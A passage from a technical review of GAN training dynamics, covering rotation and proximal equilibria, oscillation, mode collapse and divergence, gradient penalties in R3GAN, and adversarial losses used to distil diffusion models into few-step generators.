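They tried to strengthen the effect with competitive gradient descent, in which each player anticipates the other's next step. On CIFAR-10, this method with a Wasserstein loss and no explicit penalty reached a higher Inception Score than any other combination they tested, but it took considerably more computation than the fastest alternative. They regard this as evidence for their theory, but the rotation account also predicts it. In the pure coupling game, competitive gradient descent is exactly the implicit update described earlier, which shrinks the orbit. In their quadratic example,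 it turns the 4.2% growth at equal steps into a 4.4% contraction. The method therefore both damps rotation and stabilises their preferred kind of point.

Other researchers agree that Nash equilibria are the wrong target but still want training to converge. Berard and colleagues think a stable point may be enough. They attribute part of the difficulty of reaching one to rotation, and recommend methods that damp the rotation. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) give examples of the original GAN and several variants that have no local Nash equilibrium. They propose using the proximal equilibrium instead, in which the discriminator may improve its reply within a neighbourhood whose size depends on a parameter λ. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) adopts the proximal equilibrium as a general notion of GAN convergence.

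In the local quadratic model, if moving the reply by a distance d costs the discriminator λd², the generator's effective curvature becomes

a + b²/(c + 2λ).

For very large λ this is a, as in the Nash condition, and for λ = 0 it is the Stackelberg value a + b²/c. The earlier example with a = −1, b = 2 and c = 0.5 is a proximal equilibrium for λ below 1.75. But the definition excludes the example from Schäfer and colleagues for every λ, because the discriminator in that example can improve with even the smallest move. The dispute is therefore about whether a discriminator that could still improve locally is a defect or a benefit.

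### Oscillation, mode collapse and divergence

Descriptions of GAN training often call several different failures "instability" or "collapse". The small models do not predict all of them equally well.

| Failure | Typical signs | Prediction of the small models |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | losses or samples change repeatedly, with weights bounded | weakly damped rotation or a limit cycle |
| Mode collapse | samples cover only part of the data, sometimes with steady losses | none from the Dirac-GAN, which has only one kind of sample |
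| Numerical divergence | gradients or weights grow without limit | an outward spiral, or steps beyond the stable limit |

Oscillation can lead to mode collapse. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) gives an example in which the generator's samples fill the interval from −a to a, where a is now the generator's parameter, and the correct value is a = 1. During training, a swings around 1 with damping c. If the first swing is wide enough to reach a = 0, all samples coincide. This happens when a starts above

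1 + e^(cπ/√(1−c²)),

which is 2.4 for c = 0.1 and 7.1 for c = 0.5. More damping therefore prevents the collapse over a wider range of starting points. The example relies on a discriminator with a kink, and a second example shows that accumulated errors from finite steps can have the same result.

Mode collapse also has separate causes. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Durr, Mroueh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the generator with a set of particles, one per sample, and a kernel that determines how strongly moving one particle moves the others. Changing the kernel caused a transition to mode collapse. Gradient penalties of intermediate strength gave the best convergence by damping the motion just enough to prevent oscillation (critical damping).

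Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) report the best-documented case of divergence at scale in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They trained class-conditional GANs on ImageNet with a hinge loss, which has no logarithm. A network of 81.5 million parameters ran for a million iterations without collapsing on minibatches of up to 1,024 images, but collapsed after 732,000 iterations on minibatches of 2,048. Networks with about twice as many parameters collapsed after roughly 150,000 to 300,000 iterations. The comparison of minibatch sizes doesn't prove that less gradient noise is harmful, because the run with minibatches of 2,048 had used almost 50% more samples when it collapsed than the run with 1,024 used in total.

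Before the collapse, the discriminator's loss approached zero. It classified over 98% of training images correctly but only 50 to 55% of unseen ones, so it had memorised the training set. In a few of the generator's layers, the largest singular value, a measure of how much a layer can amplify its input, grew steadily and then exploded. Limiting these values did not prevent the collapse. A slope penalty on the discriminator (R1) did prevent it, but at the recommended strength of 10 it lowered the Inception Score by 45%. At 1, the lowest strength that avoided sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20%.

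A discriminator with almost no loss is far from the equilibrium where it outputs ½, so the eigenvalues at that equilibrium cannot explain this failure. It looks more like the discriminator overpowering the generator. Brock and colleagues could not attribute the instability to either network alone and concluded that it arises from their interaction.

### A simplified baseline

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, separated divergence from mode collapse in an experiment. Their model, R3GAN, has a paired loss that compares each generated sample with a real one. In the sign convention used here it is

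L = E f(s_real − s_gen), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

The original loss rewards the generator for moving all its samples just past one boundary between real and generated data, even if they all land in the same place. The paired loss compares generated samples with real samples of every kind. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this removes the local minima corresponding to missing modes.

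Pairing does not damp the oscillation where the data are infinitely thin. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample's logit is always 0, so the paired loss equals −log(1 + e^(ψθ)), which is the original loss without its constant. The players therefore follow the same circles. Huang and colleagues likewise prove that training with their loss does not always converge without penalties, and that adding R1 or R2 (the same penalty on generated samples) restores local convergence.

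They tested the combinations with small residual networks on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits in 1,000 possible ways.

| Loss | With R1 only | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original logarithmic | diverged | 693 of 1,000 combinations |
| Paired logarithmic | diverged | all 1,000 combinations |

The second penalty prevented divergence under both losses, and pairing then prevented the mode collapse. Stability alone was therefore not enough for full coverage.

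The convergence theorems cover the R1 penalty, so the failures with R1 alone also show the limits of local theory. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. In every diverging run, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. Early in training, generated samples lie far from real ones, so a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real samples but very steep around the generated ones. R1 alone had been enough in other networks, including those of Brock and colleagues, so whether a GAN needs both penalties seems to depend on its architecture.

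R3GAN also uses small step sizes, Adam without momentum and no normalisation layers. Huang and colleagues report that GANs often fail to train if they lack a convergent objective, use momentum or larger steps, or have normalisation layers. On photographs of faces (FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels), R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 (lower is better). Little of this gain came directly from the loss. In shorter runs, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52, which rose to 12.46 when Huang and colleagues removed its special features. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05. They argue that stable training made the better design usable.

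These results weaken one part of Schäfer and colleagues' argument, because R3GAN produces excellent images even though its penalties measure slopes with the ordinary pixel distance. But a penalised discriminator keeps learning alongside the generator, so competition may contribute too. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on ImageNet at resolutions above 64 × 64 pixels or on large text-to-image tasks.

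### Adversarial training of few-step generators

Adversarial losses now have an important use in speeding up diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. Distillation trains a student network to create an image in one or a few steps. Many distillation methods use a discriminator to compare the student's output with real images or with the original model's output. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists examples for images, video and super-resolution.

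Most developers do not rely on the adversarial loss alone. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) calls one-step distillation "extremely difficult" and adds a stage of adversarial pre-training to stabilise it, with discriminators initialised from pretrained networks. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes the common practice of freezing a copy of a diffusion model and training only small discriminator heads on top of it. Its own method combines the adversarial loss with a second objective that matches the original model's distribution. *AdvDMD* (2026) reuses the discriminator as a reward model for reinforcement learning, with a separate training schedule for stability.

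*StocBench* (2026) combines a hinge loss with an R1 gradient penalty and a term that trains the student to imitate its teacher. It updates the discriminator five times per generator update to keep the discriminator ahead of the generator and the training signal stable. With the original saturating loss, these extra updates could have stalled the generator.

*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) is the closest modern test of Yadav and colleagues' remark. It uses alternating updates and a single logarithmic loss in its non-saturating form. The generator starts from the weights of a diffusion model. The discriminator passes images through a frozen pretrained encoder, blends the resulting features with fixed random weights and feeds them to trainable heads, each of which outputs many logits. With SDXL, the one-step generator reached an FID of 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the original multi-step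 model. With SD3.5-M, the figures were 13.73 and 18.01. Logarithmic losses and alternating updates can therefore work at this scale, but only with several safeguards.

| Discriminator for SDXL | Best FID |
|---|---|
| Transformer heads without limits on their steepness | collapsed |
| With limits and R1 on the average logit | 14.54 |
| Also with new random blending every 5,000 steps | 12.08 |
| Also with the slope penalty on every logit | 11.03 |

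The last change helps because the slopes of different logits can cancel in the average, which hides them from ordinary R1.

With fixed blending, the FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. The gap between the discriminator's average logits for real and generated images stayed large and almost constant, as did its reliance on particular features. This does not look like the rotation in the Dirac-GAN, where the discriminator swings as widely as the generator. However, these measurements are averages and could hide rotation in individual directions.

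Li and colleagues argue that the generator and discriminator had adapted to one blend of features, leaving errors that barely showed up in it. When they gave a trained discriminator a new random blend, it could no longer separate real from generated images. Two standard remedies for overfitting hardly helped, but renewing the blend during training did. Each renewal also briefly weakens the discriminator, though, so the improvement may have come partly from restraining a discriminator that was too strong.

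In one comparison, a slope penalty in the encoder's feature space gave an FID of 13.65, worse than the 12.08 from ordinary R1, which penalizes slopes in pixel space. This bears on the objection to pixel distances, because the feature-space penalty should have worked better if perceptual similarity were what was missing.

The balance between the generator and discriminator remains a problem for ROAD. Its middle-sized encoder gave the best FID, 12.08, compared with 15.14 for a smaller encoder and 16.33 for a larger one. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to that balance, and say that renewing the blend improves it but does not solve the problem.
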